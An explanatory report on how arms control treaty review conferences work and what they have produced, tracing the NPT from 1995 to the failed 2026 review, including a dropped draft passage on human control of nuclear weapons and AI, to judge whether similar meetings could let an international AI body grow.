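# What treaty review conferences have added to arms control and safety regimes, and whether they would let an international AI body grow

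## What a review conference is and what it can decide

A review conference is a meeting at which the countries legally bound by a treaty, its states parties, assess how the treaty is working and try to agree on further steps. Many arms control and safety treaties provide for regular review conferences, most often every five years. The best-known are those of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), held since 1975. A successful conference usually adopts a final document that describes how members have carried out the treaty and lists what they promise to do next. Several conferences have ended without one.

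Review conferences matter to anyone designing a new international institution because they give members scheduled occasions to enlarge a treaty's rules, powers or institutions. An international AI body would probably start with a narrow remit and few powers. Whether it grew would depend on its members having such occasions and using them. Older treaties provide five decades of evidence on how often governments do so.

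The clauses that create review conferences give part of the reason for holding them. Article XII of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) requires members to check that the treaty's purposes and provisions "are being realised", and to take new science and technology into account. Checking lets members see whether a bargain has been kept. Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons gave up the right to acquire them in exchange for promises about disarmament and peaceful nuclear technology, and at each review they can ask what became of those promises. Members need to consider new science because a ban written in 1972 must cover organisms that nobody could make then. Revill, Borrie and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing for Success at the Ninth Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Review*, quote the BWC expert Nicholas Sims, who described reviews as "putting flesh on the bare bones" of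 a short text. They also point out that BWC members have never really carried out the systematic scientific review that Article XII demands.

### Five review clauses

| Treaty | What it bans or requires | Review clause | Standing body |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT (1968) | Bars nuclear-armed members from passing on nuclear weapons and all other members from acquiring them; commits all to disarmament talks | Article VIII(3): one conference after five years, then more at five-year intervals if a majority asks | None of its own; the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out inspections |
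| BWC (1972) | Bans developing, making, stockpiling or acquiring biological and toxin weapons | Article XII: one conference five years after the treaty takes effect | None; a small support unit |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC, 1993) | Bans chemical weapons and requires members to destroy their stocks and admit inspectors | Article VIII(22): special sessions after the fifth and tenth years, then every five years unless members decide otherwise | The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) |
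| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW, 1980) | Bans or restricts particular weapons, such as mines and incendiaries, through separate protocols | Article 8: a conference at members' request; any one member may ask for a review if ten years pass without a conference | None; a small support unit |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety (1994) | Requires members to regulate the safety of their civil nuclear power plants and report on it | Articles 20 and 21: review meetings at most three years apart | None of its own; the IAEA is the secretariat |

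Some of these clauses require fewer conferences than the regular calendar suggests. The BWC's text guarantees only one. When members met for it in 1980, they agreed on a period in which to hold a second, and in 1991 they recommended a review at least every five years, according to the *Background information document submitted by the Implementation Support Unit* (2018). In 2011 they made that recommendation a decision. NPT members did something similar in 1995, when they agreed to keep meeting every five years without anyone having to request it.

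The clauses also differ in the kind of review they set up. A CWC review is a special session of a conference that already meets every year, within an organisation that has its own council and inspectors. CCW members can use a review to adopt amendments or new protocols, because Article 8 lets the same conference consider both. Review meetings under the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) centre on national reports. Every member must submit one beforehand and may question the others about theirs in confidence.

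### How a review runs, and where one state can stop it

The NPT is the natural model, partly because the BWC borrowed its rules of procedure. VCDNP (2023), a research centre in Vienna, describes a cycle that begins three years before the conference. A preparatory committee, open to all members, meets for two weeks in each of those years. It settles dates, nominates a president and drafts the agenda and the rules. It is also supposed to send the conference agreed recommendations on substance, but it never has, because governments do not want to commit to wording before the real negotiation starts. An objection at this stage has little effect, since the chair issues the draft as a personal working paper and the process continues.

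The conference then has to adopt its rules of procedure and its agenda, and an objection at this stage can stall it. The rules allow a simple majority to settle procedural questions, but VCDNP notes that NPT members have never voted even on those, and a quarrel over the agenda paralysed the 2005 conference.

Three to five days of general debate follow, in which ministers and ambassadors read out national positions and there is nothing to adopt or block. Three main committees then divide the work: one covers disarmament, one covers non-proliferation and regional questions, and one covers peaceful uses. Smaller subsidiary bodies take up the hardest topics. Committee chairs circulate draft reports after about a week, and delegations argue over them for roughly another week. From 2000 to 2023 no main committee adopted a substantive report. Even delegations that were close to agreement on peaceful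 uses held back, because they did not want to concede one part of the bargain while the others were unsettled. If a committee cannot agree, the conference continues and the chair passes the draft to the president.

In the last week, delegations negotiate over drafts by the president, who merges the committee texts, takes comments in plenary, and assigns individual diplomats to settle single paragraphs. The president sometimes also invites 15 to 25 influential states into a closed group, which the excluded states tend to resent. Going through the text in order rarely works, because each government cares intensely about a few paragraphs and few will concede one before they know what they will get elsewhere. *The Clock Ticks Down* (Elbahtimy, 2026) reports that in 2026, two full plenary sessions on the second revised draft ran out before delegations had finished commenting on the preamble.

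On the final day the president puts the text to the plenary for adoption by consensus, which means that no state formally objects. A single state can therefore block the text, which Verma (2026) calls an effective veto for each member.

Rule 28 of the draft rules for 2026, which appear in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), allows a vote on a matter of substance, but only after members have exhausted all efforts at consensus. The president then delays the vote by 48 hours and keeps looking for agreement. After that, a text passes if it wins two-thirds of the votes cast and those in favour are a majority of all the states taking part. Abstentions do not count as votes, so a text can meet the first condition and fail the second. If 150 states took part, with 70 in favour, 20 against and 60 abstaining, the text would have more than two-thirds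 of the votes but fall six short of the 76 it needs.

Nobody has tested this at an NPT or BWC review conference. One reason is that negotiations run until the last afternoon, so a 48-hour delay would outlast the conference. VCDNP gives more weight to another reason, that members fear a vote would weaken whatever they adopted and damage the treaty over time. Most of the BWC veterans Revill and colleagues interviewed said much the same, though some experts favour voting if nothing else will produce progress. The veto therefore rests more on habit than on the rules. CWC members, who have their own rules, do vote when they cannot reach consensus.

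States have also reached consensus while still disagreeing. *Unpacking the Challenge of Consensus at the NPT Review Conference*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes the first NPT review in 1975, when the president wrote most of the declaration and delegations allowed its adoption on condition that their reservations went on the record. In 1985 the final document recorded a disagreement over a nuclear test ban, and one scholar called the outcome a "bogus consensus". Only the 2000 conference agreed on both a full review of the past and a plan for the future without such caveats.

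The effect of a blocked text depends on the treaty. If an NPT review fails, the treaty and the IAEA's inspections carry on as before. BWC members, however, have to agree on some decisions just to keep existing arrangements, so a veto can end them. Revill and colleagues warn that the support unit ceases to exist if members do not renew its mandate, the written instruction that allows it to operate, and that the meetings between reviews, known as the intersessional programme, stop unless members agree to continue them or postpone the decision. A veto does much less at a nuclear safety meeting. Members adopt the public summary by consensus, so one state can remove content from it, but by then the questioning of the national reports has already taken place.

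### Six kinds of output

What comes out of a review can be sorted by how much it changes the treaty's rules or machinery, from least to most.

1. Reaffirmation. Members repeat an existing commitment, as the 2010 NPT conference did with thirteen disarmament steps from 2000.
2. Additional understanding. Members record an agreed reading of a treaty article without amending it. In BWC practice the term covers any text that interprets or elaborates a provision, or gives guidance on how to carry it out.
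3. Politically binding measure. Governments promise to do something new, though nobody can enforce it as treaty law. The model is the confidence-building measure, an exchange of information meant to show that a state is keeping its obligations. BWC members agreed on the first of these in 1986, including data on laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease.
4. New office or working group. Members create something with staff or a task, such as the BWC's expert group on verification in 1991 or its support unit in 2006.
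5. Negotiating mandate. Members instruct a group to draft a legally binding text.
6. Legally binding change. Members adopt an amendment or a new protocol, or take a decision that the treaty itself makes binding, such as the NPT's extension in 1995.

These kinds of output are not always easy to tell apart. In 1991 BWC members stated that the ban covers agents harmful to animals and plants as well as humans. The BWC Implementation Support Unit lists this as something the conference "reaffirmed", while international lawyers treat it as an interpretation, which would move it from the first kind to the second. A stronger output does not necessarily do more good, since a three-person office that answers its mail every day may achieve more than a protocol that few governments ratify.

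A regime can also grow outside its scheduled reviews. The BWC's only mandate to negotiate a binding instrument came from a special conference in 1994. The 1991 review had prepared for it by creating the expert group and agreeing that a majority of members could call a conference to consider the group's report, which a majority later did.

### The legal weight of a consensus text

Outcomes short of the sixth kind can still have legal effect. Article 31(3)(a) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 treaty about how treaties work, requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take into account "any subsequent agreement between the parties" about its interpretation or application. A final document can contain such an agreement.

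The International Law Commission (2022), the UN body of jurists that works on codifying international law, addressed the legal effect of conference decisions in Conclusion 11 of its 2018 conclusions. That effect depends first on the treaty and the rules of procedure. Beyond that, a decision counts as a subsequent agreement in so far as it expresses "agreement in substance" between the parties on what the treaty means, whatever procedure they used to adopt it. Consensus alone does not prove such agreement, because it shows only that nobody formally objected, and a government can stay silent while disliking the text. *The False Binary* (2026), from the London think tank BASIC, also distinguishes a consensus document from genuine consensus.

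The Commission illustrates the test with examples. At a 2002 meeting on the Convention on Biological Diversity, the president declared that a set of principles on invasive species had been adopted, although Australia maintained its formal objection. Because of that objection, the principles cannot be a subsequent agreement. The leading example of texts that can be subsequent agreements is the BWC's additional understandings. Article I of that treaty bans biological agents and toxins without specifying whom or what they must harm, and the 1991 statement about animals and plants filled that gap.

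A treaty's members can sometimes settle the meaning of an unclear clause by agreeing on how to read it, without formally amending the treaty. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste has a badly worded clause on how many ratifications an amendment needs. In 2011 its members decided by consensus that the clause meant three-quarters of the states that were parties when they adopted the amendment. The UN's legal office had favoured counting the current membership, which was larger and growing. Members had debated whether they needed a formal amendment to do this, but went ahead without one. Japan joined the consensus but put on record that it accepted the reading only in that instance.

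An interpreter must weigh a subsequent agreement along with the treaty's wording, context and purpose, and the agreement does not automatically override them. If states later apply the treaty differently, that suggests they never meant the decision as a binding reading. The International Law Commission also observes that parties often don't intend a decision to have any particular legal significance. Yet it rejects the view that a conference without power to bind its members can produce only political commitments. Conclusion 11 does not cover the CWC's conference, because that conference is an organ of an international organisation. A separate conclusion covers such organs and allows their practice to contribute to interpretation too.

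Under most treaties, governments must ratify a formal amendment at home before it binds them. Members at a nuclear safety review can adopt an amendment by consensus. They can also vote by two-thirds to send it to a diplomatic conference, which can adopt it with the support of two-thirds of all parties. The amendment takes effect only after three-quarters of the parties have ratified it, and at first only for those that have. A new CCW protocol takes effect once twenty states have consented to it, and binds only those that consent. But an additional understanding applies to every member's obligations from the day it is adopted, without going through any parliament, which partly explains why diplomats have relied on it so heavily.

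The NPT has the strictest amendment rules of the five, and it has never been amended. A majority of all members must approve an amendment, including all five recognised nuclear-weapon states and every member then on the IAEA's governing board. The same states must then ratify it.

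## The Non-Proliferation Treaty from 1995 to 2010: permanent extension and lists of promises

The only legally binding change to come out of an NPT review was the 1995 decision to make the treaty permanent. Article X(2) required a conference twenty-five years after the treaty took effect in 1970 to decide whether it should continue indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods". The decision required a majority of the parties, so no single state could veto it.

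The clause goes back to worries inside the Western alliance. According to King's College London's history of the treaty (2026), West Germany and Italy balked in 1967 at renouncing nuclear weapons for good because they doubted that American protection would last. They wanted a right to leave at fixed intervals, which the United States and the Soviet Union both opposed. The compromise was the treaty's review clause and the single decision on duration under Article X(2). American allies were supposed to use these occasions to reconsider their security, but by the 1990s the governments with the most to gain from them were outside the alliance.

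### The bargain of 1995

The United States, the European Union's members and other Western governments lobbied hard to make the treaty permanent. Opponents urged members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a grouping of mostly developing countries, to hold out for a series of shorter extensions, because each renewal would give them another chance to win concessions on disarmament. Non-aligned governments were divided on this, and by the end the supporters of permanence had the votes. But a narrow vote would have left a large and resentful minority inside the treaty, so the supporters had a reason to offer something in return for wider agreement.

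The nuclear powers made some of their concessions before the conference opened on 17 April 1995. Egypt and Nigeria had long pressed them for better security assurances, meaning promises not to attack non-nuclear members with nuclear weapons and to help them if someone else did. King's College London finds that this pressure had little visible effect before 1995. On 5 and 6 April 1995, the five nuclear-weapon states issued new statements, and on 11 April the UN Security Council took note of them in a resolution. Only China's promise not to attack was unconditional, and none of the statements was a treaty. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, also mentions new withdrawals of nuclear weapons and the dropping of a proposed ten-year "easy opt-out" from the nuclear test ban then under negotiation.

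At the conference, South Africa argued for binding the nuclear powers to step-by-step disarmament, and Canada wanted all members to account for what they had done. The president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, combined these ideas with the extension in three linked decisions. He called them "a fair and equitable balance of interests" in the official record (United Nations, 1995). According to Rauf and Johnson, in *After the NPT's Indefinite Extension*, 174 of the 178 parties approved them without a vote.

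The texts appear in King's College London's *Materials from Previous Review Conferences* (2026). The extension decision, a single sentence with a long preamble, records that "a majority exists" for indefinite extension and concludes that the treaty shall therefore continue indefinitely. This satisfied Article X(2) without a vote, so reluctant governments did not have to vote against extension.

In return, the non-nuclear states got a stronger review process, with automatic reviews every five years and annual preparatory meetings that would discuss substance as well as procedure. Reviews would also have to identify what members should do next.

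They also got the Principles and Objectives, a list of twenty paragraphs that later reviews could measure progress against. It called for a comprehensive test ban treaty by 1996, immediate talks on a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear arsenals.

The Arab states held out longest, because once the treaty was permanent they could no longer threaten to end it if other members did nothing about Israel's nuclear capabilities. Russia, Britain and the United States, the treaty's depositaries (the governments that keep its official records), so sponsored a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The conference also passed this resolution without a vote.

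Some non-nuclear states said they wanted "permanence with accountability". The exchange was legally unequal because the extension needed no further action, whereas the disarmament promises were only politically binding. By agreeing to the extension, the non-nuclear states had also used up the leverage that the decision gave them. The Principles asked the nuclear powers to exercise "utmost restraint" until a test ban took effect. China tested a weapon on 15 May, three days after the conference closed. In June, France announced a series of up to eight tests, which it said it needed before it could sign a ban (Acronym Institute, *ACRONYM Report No.7*, 1995).

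The conference also failed at its ordinary job of reviewing the treaty's past five years of operation. Members agreed on safeguards, nuclear safety and several other subjects but deadlocked on disarmament, where the non-nuclear states wanted much more than the nuclear powers would offer. Heads of delegation had also focused mostly on the extension until the last two days. The conference ended without a final declaration, even though North Korea and Iraq had both broken their inspection agreements during the period under review. The declaration needed consensus, whereas the extension, which the same delegations settled in the same four weeks, had a deadline and needed only a majority.

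### The record since 1975

A failed review was not unusual. Members have held eleven review conferences since 1975 and adopted a substantive final document at four, in one case only in part. *NPT Review Conference 2026*, from the Indian defence research institute MP-IDSA, lists 1995 as a fifth success, but members adopted the extension package that year, not a review.

| Year | Substantive final document? | What lay behind the outcome |
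|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Yes | A forceful Swedish president wrote most of a short declaration |
| 1980 | No | Disputes over disarmament and nuclear exports |
| 1985 | Yes | The text recorded members' disagreement over a test ban |
| 1990 | No | Disagreement over a test ban |
| 1995 | No | Deadlock on disarmament; members adopted the extension package |
| 2000 | Yes | Nuclear and non-nuclear states agreed on thirteen disarmament steps |
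| 2005 | No | Disputes over the agenda and over the standing of the 2000 document |
| 2010 | In part | Members adopted a 64-point action plan but only took note of the review |
| 2015 | No | Dispute over a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction |
| 2022 | No | Russia rejected wording on a Ukrainian nuclear power plant |
| 2026 | No | No agreement, with wording on Iran the main obstacle |

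The test ban comes up so often in the early years because non-aligned states used it to judge whether the nuclear powers were meeting their obligations under the treaty. The NPT was the only treaty in which those powers had accepted a legal duty to negotiate on disarmament, and its reviews were one of the few places where other states could press them on that duty.

### Thirteen steps and sixty-four actions

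The 2000 review reached agreement on disarmament because the main opponents, the five nuclear-weapon states and the New Agenda Coalition, negotiated with each other directly. The coalition was a group of seven non-nuclear states that included Brazil, Egypt and South Africa. The two sides met privately but were deadlocked by the Wednesday of the final week. On Thursday, Britain and the United States offered to accept the draft as it stood if the coalition would do the same. Russia and France agreed, and China eventually did too, although it disliked a paragraph on transparency.

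Even then, Iraq nearly blocked the document, because it was attending and could object to any criticism of its record. Negotiators stopped the clock on Friday night and agreed on milder wording about Iraq on Saturday.

The draft became the thirteen practical steps. They included bringing the test ban treaty into force, a halt to testing in the meantime, a treaty within five years to end the production of nuclear material for weapons, further American and Russian reductions, and regular reports from all members. In the sixth step, the nuclear powers gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals.

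Members disagreed almost immediately about what the steps required. Some read the sixth step as unconditional. Others pointed to the eleventh, which described general and complete disarmament, including conventional weapons, as the ultimate objective. They argued that Article VI of the treaty requires states to pursue nuclear disarmament and general disarmament in parallel, and that Article VI, unlike the steps, is legally binding.

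Later events made several of the steps obsolete. One called for preserving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Russian missile defences, but the United States gave notice of withdrawal from it before the next preparatory meeting in 2002. In 2004 the United States and France tried to stop the preparatory committee's recommendations from emphasising the steps, because they did not want to recognise them as open-ended commitments. The committee could not agree on an agenda for the 2005 review, partly because delegations linked the agenda's wording to the status of the 2000 document. The list of steps, the most ambitious that an NPT review had adopted, therefore helped to paralyse the 2005 review.

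The mood was better in 2010. President Obama had committed the United States to seeking a world without nuclear weapons, and he and his Russian counterpart had just signed New START, a treaty limiting their long-range arsenals. The conference adopted a plan of 64 actions, with 22 on disarmament, 24 on non-proliferation and 18 on peaceful uses of nuclear energy. A separate part dealt with the Middle East.

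However, members adopted only the recommendations. They merely took note of the much longer review of the previous five years, which a footnote made the president's own responsibility. The conference's only proposal for new machinery was in that review, so members took note of it without adopting it. The proposal was to add one staff officer to the UN's disarmament office to support the review cycle, funded by voluntary contributions.

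Observers with opposite priorities thought the 2010 text was weak. Godsberg (2010), in *NPT RevCon ends with a consensus Final Document*, noted that earlier committee drafts had called for negotiating disarmament agreements within a fixed time. The final version only "notes" such proposals, which in UN usage is weaker than "welcomes". The Hudson Institute's *The 2010 NPT Review Conference Final Document* (2010), hostile to the Obama administration's approach, objected that members had reaffirmed all thirteen steps from 2000 even though some referred to defunct treaties. It also argued that the United States had won almost nothing on non-proliferation in exchange.

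### What became of the promises

Gaillot (2026), in *Is the NPT too big to fail?*, judges that the plans of 2000 and 2010 remain largely unimplemented, especially on disarmament. That seems right overall, but the individual promises fared quite differently.

Negotiators finished the test ban treaty in September 1996, within the deadline set by the Principles and Objectives. It is hard to say how much credit the 1995 conference deserves, since the talks had begun in January 1994. The review conferences counted 56 ratifications in 2000 and 153 in 2010, and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies gives 178 for 2026. The treaty is still not in force, because every state on a specified list must ratify it first. The US Senate refused to ratify it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, although the nuclear powers had undertaken in 2010 to ratify it "with all expediency". The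 treaty has nevertheless produced an organisation in Vienna to run its verification system. The five nuclear powers have also observed a halt to testing since 1996, though the United States threatened in November 2025 to resume.

**A cut-off treaty** would ban the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for bombs. The 1995 conference called for negotiations to start immediately in the Conference on Disarmament, a separate body in Geneva. That body had agreed on a mandate in March 1995 but did not set up a negotiating committee until August 1998. The 2000 review conference regretted that the negotiations had not gone ahead and asked for a treaty within five years. In 2010 NPT members again asked for talks to begin immediately. In 2026 the Conference on Disarmament was still deadlocked, with no agreed programme of work. NPT members could urge it to act but could not instruct it,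 and they had no negotiating body of their own.

The 2010 document was unusually specific about the Middle East. The UN Secretary-General and the three depositaries were to convene a conference in 2012 on a zone free of weapons of mass destruction, choose a host country and appoint a facilitator to prepare it. Godsberg reports that this was the least Egypt and its allies would accept in return for not blocking consensus. Israel, which has never joined the NPT, had already said it would not attend. A Finnish facilitator took up the work, but in 2012 he announced a postponement, and the conference never took place. Its sponsors and the Arab states were still arguing over it at the 2015 review. In 2018 supporters of the zone took the idea to the UN General Assembly, which can act by majority vote, and the Assembly set up a separate conference that has since met six times in New York.

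**Reporting by the nuclear powers.** The twelfth step of 2000 asked all members for regular reports on disarmament. Many non-nuclear states took this to mean a report in a standard format at every meeting. The nuclear powers replied that "regular" did not have to mean every meeting, and they accepted no standard format. In 2002 France and the United States refused any timetable that mentioned the reporting commitments, and the preparatory committee spent its first week without an agreed timetable. The 2010 plan asked for less, encouraging the nuclear powers to agree on a standard format and calling on them to report on their disarmament efforts in 2014. The United States had by then published the size of its stockpile on its own initiative. The final draft in 2026 would have reserved time at the next review to discuss the reports of all five nuclear powers. Gaillot says members regarded this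 passage as agreed, but it lapsed with the rest of the draft.

At least one action from the 2010 review was carried out. Russia and the United States promised to bring New START into force, and they did. They later extended the treaty, which expired in February 2026 with no successor. But they had signed it before the 2010 review opened, and the test ban talks were also under way before the 1995 review, so neither case shows that a review can start something new.

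### How inspections grew instead

The NPT's inspections changed far more than its disarmament promises did, and most of the work on them took place at the IAEA in Vienna. The treaty made the agency responsible for checking that non-nuclear members do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and left the details to the agency and its Board of Governors, which has 35 member states and meets several times a year.

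The system the Board approved in 1971 worked like an audit. Each state declared its nuclear material and reported any changes, and inspectors checked the accounts against what they found at the declared sites. Industrial countries had wanted as little intrusion as possible, so inspectors did not look for undeclared plants. They spent most of their effort on Canada, West Germany and Japan, which had large nuclear industries and, by the 1980s, little apparent interest in a bomb.

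Iraq exposed the weakness by secretly trying to make material for nuclear weapons while it was an NPT member with an inspection agreement. The agency uncovered the full extent of the programme in 1991, when a Security Council mandate gave its inspectors much wider access.

The agency's secretariat then drew up reforms and divided them by the legal authority they needed. Existing agreements already allowed some of them, such as taking environmental samples at declared sites, installing remote monitoring equipment and studying open sources. Others required states to accept new obligations. After long negotiations, the Board approved these in May 1997 as the Model Additional Protocol, a standard text that each state can sign with the agency.

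A state with a protocol in force must describe all of its nuclear activities, including uranium mining and waste. The agency compares that description with other information, such as commercial satellite images. It can also take environmental samples across the whole country and visit further locations to clear up inconsistencies. The old system could show that a declaration was correct, but the protocol also helps inspectors judge whether it is complete, which they had failed to do in Iraq.

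Although the Board could write the protocol, it could not impose it on states. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) shows that states have brought their protocols into force at very different speeds. Australia's was in force less than three months after the Board approved it in 1997. The Board approved Algeria's in 2004, but Algeria did not sign it until 2018, and it was still not in force at the end of 2024.

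Even so, adoption has spread widely. The 2010 review conference counted 102 states applying an additional protocol. By 2026 the James Martin Center put the figure at 144, with another 12 that had signed but not ratified. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* excludes nuclear-armed states and counts 137 of the other 188 states (73 per cent) as having a protocol at the end of 2024. Another 47 had only the older kind of safeguards agreement.

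Review conferences only commented on this work. The 1995 Principles said that members should support the Board's decisions and that the agency should get better at detecting undeclared activity. Since the Board was still negotiating at the time, that backing may have helped. In 2000 members "fully endorsed" the protocol's measures, as quoted by the Hudson Institute. In 2010 they called the protocol a "significant confidence-building measure" and encouraged states to adopt it, but added that each state was free to decide. The failed draft of 2022 also only encouraged adoption. Hiroshima for Peace reports that Brazil, for one, opposes making a voluntary measure the standard for inspections. The reviews' language got no stronger after 2000, and if anything weakened, while the number of protocols kept rising, so states do not seem to have needed a review conference's encouragement to sign.

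The Board acted again in 2005, the year the NPT review produced nothing. It decided that the original small quantities protocol, which suspends most inspection requirements for states with very little nuclear material, was a weakness in the system and approved a stricter version, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* recounts. The 2010 NPT review encouraged states to switch. By the end of 2024 only 15 states still had the original version.

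Export rules followed a similar course. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal club of exporting countries, agreed to sell nuclear goods only to non-nuclear states that accepted inspections of all their nuclear material. NPT members had argued about that condition at their review conferences for years, and they endorsed it for new supply arrangements only in 1995.

Unlike the NPT's own meetings, the IAEA had technical staff who could draft proposals and a small Board that could keep working on them until it reached a decision. But the Board had also tolerated the gap in the 1971 system for twenty years, until the discovery in Iraq persuaded governments to accept more intrusive inspections.

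## The Non-Proliferation Treaty from 2015 to 2026: three reviews without agreement

NPT members have not adopted a substantive final document since 2010. The three review conferences since then all broke down at the end, each time over a passage about one region.

In 2015 and 2022, disputes over a few lines kept members from adopting any of the draft document. The 2015 dispute was about a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, which members had promised for 2012 and never held. The United States blocked consensus over the draft's new proposal for that conference, according to Flatoff and Kimball's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), a report for the Arms Control Association in Washington. The 2022 dispute was about Ukraine, where Russian forces had seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, the largest in Europe, earlier that year. Russia objected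 to text about its control over Ukrainian nuclear facilities, as UN News reported in *UN chief disappointed nuclear treaty conference ends without consensus* (2022).

### Five drafts in seventeen days

The 2026 conference opened in New York on 27 April in even worse conditions. Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear facilities under IAEA inspection in June 2025 and again in early 2026. Many governments wanted the conference to criticise Iran for breaking its inspection agreement. On the first day the United States led a long protest against Iran's nomination as one of about 35 vice-presidents, a largely ceremonial post.

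Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese ambassador who presided, tried to leave plenty of time for negotiation. He circulated a thirteen-page "zero draft" on 6 May, ten days into the conference, and followed it with four revisions (Rev.1 to Rev.4). In the scathing *The Bomb Wins Again* (2026), the former IAEA official Rauf praises him for this and for doing without the usual closed group of influential states. *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that most delegations welcomed the zero draft's reaffirmation of the commitments from 1995, 2000 and 2010.

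Two passages changed as follows.

| Draft | Iran | Human control and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 6 May | Criticism of Iran's safeguards record; concern about attacks on Iranian nuclear sites | Human control over nuclear weapons at all times; measures against risks from emerging technologies |
| Rev.1, 13 May | Milder criticism and support for a diplomatic solution; no mention of the attacks on Iran | AI now named among the risks |
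| Rev.2, 17 May | Support for a diplomatic solution | Human control and AI risks both still included |
| Rev.3, 21 May | No diplomatic solution; a new sentence ruling out Iranian nuclear weapons | Both gone, with a general phrase about emerging technologies instead |
| Rev.4, 22 May | The same sentence, in a bracketed paragraph | The general phrase only |

Iran and the United States each rejected half of the zero draft's text on Iran. Iran would not accept being singled out as a proliferation concern, and the United States thought the paragraph on attacks implicated it. Viet responded in Rev.1 with a general warning against attacking any peaceful nuclear facility, naming no country. But the revised text still referred to "concerns regarding Iran's nuclear programme", and the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* reports that Iran complained about this and about the loss of the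 reference to the attacks.

In Rev.3, Viet added the sentence that the conference later could not agree on: "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The treaty already bars Iran, as a non-nuclear member, from acquiring them, so the sentence added little in law. Iran objected to being named alone in a document that otherwise treated members equally. Elbahtimy (2026), in *One Day To Go*, thought the wording was tougher than the earlier drafts but milder than the condemnation that some Western and Gulf governments wanted.

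Rev.4 went out around midnight, as the final day began. Viet had cut the text to eight pages by dropping several subjects, including North Korea's nuclear programme and the IAEA's principles for protecting the Zaporizhzhia plant. Flatoff and Kimball attribute both of these cuts to apparent Russian objections. Viet also removed a paragraph on nuclear sharing, the stationing of American nuclear weapons in allied countries that have none of their own. Several NATO governments had resisted even mild versions of that paragraph. Only the paragraph on Iran was still in square brackets, which usually mean that delegations have not agreed on the wording.

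The disarmament passages had shrunk too. The five nuclear powers disagreed about almost everything else, but Flatoff and Kimball found that they worked together to remove specific commitments. "Urge" became "call on", and members would only have recalled the promises of earlier reviews instead of reaffirming them. Rauf reports that the American delegate said in closing, "This is called the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, not the nuclear disarmament treaty."

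The United States tried to remove the wording in support of the test ban treaty, but a large majority of members kept it in. Earlier conferences had agreed on the same goal by consensus, which probably helped, because dropping it would have meant openly going back on that agreement.

### The passage on human control

The call for human control over nuclear weapons had no such history. NPT members had barely discussed how new technology might affect nuclear risks. According to *The nuclear order and emerging technologies*, the word "technology" appeared 27 times in the unadopted 2022 draft, but only one of those uses concerned the effects of emerging technologies.

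By 2026 many governments worried that nuclear powers would build AI into the systems that warn of an attack, advise leaders and transmit orders. (Separate talks under the CCW cover weapons that select targets without a human.) Viet's zero draft called for maintaining effective human control over nuclear weapons at all times. Many delegations supported this. Several wanted the draft to go further, with some asking for an explicit requirement that humans control any decision to use nuclear weapons and others saying that the draft was too weak on AI in command systems. Viet partly met their requests in Rev.1 by adding the words "in particular artificial intelligence" to the paragraph on emerging technologies.

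*The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) describes the support as unusually broad. It lists the Non-Aligned Movement, Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea among those endorsing some version of the language. Cambodia argued that nobody can delegate the decision to use a nuclear weapon to an automated system.

Viet cut the passage in Rev.3, on 21 May, and replaced it with "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies", one item in a list of subjects that the nuclear powers might take up in voluntary talks on reducing risk. The new phrase did not mention human control or AI, and it added the word "benefits". Rev.4 kept the phrase.

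Russia is the only state that observers have named as an opponent of the AI language. Sethi and Samudra report that it called the reference unnecessary, and Rauf writes that Russia alone had opposed the language in earlier drafts. Delegations discussed the later drafts in closed sessions, so other governments may have objected privately or been glad to let Russia object. Sethi and Samudra blame the nuclear-armed states as a group, and suspect them of keeping the question open to use in bargaining. They point out that Mexico had sponsored a resolution on human control in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee the previous autumn. That committee can adopt a text by majority vote, but a president hoping for consensus at the NPT review had good reason to drop the passage if even one nuclear power disliked it.

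The passage would have been only politically binding, and the draft included no way to check whether anyone complied. Even so, two weeks of negotiation produced nothing on the subject that members could cite later.

### The last day

On the morning of 22 May, in a meeting of about twelve minutes, members set the dates for the next cycle and adopted most of a procedural report, section by section, without objection. At the end, Viet told them that Rev.4 would not achieve consensus and suspended the meeting for more consultations, according to the United Nations' transcript, *(16th meeting) Review Conference of the Parties* (2026).

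Delegates returned at about 5 p.m. Viet could still have put a text to the conference for adoption. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) describes this as one of a president's most formidable levers, because any government that wants to stop the text must then do so in public. Depending on the wording, that government would have been Iran or the United States. Viet decided not to put a text forward, and later told reporters that he had wanted to "maintain my neutrality". Rauf heard that the idea came from China.

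*Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference* (Wan, 2026) notes that the presidents of the failed 2015 and 2022 conferences submitted their final drafts. In 2026 the president, Viet, never asked for a decision, so he insisted that no state had blocked consensus.

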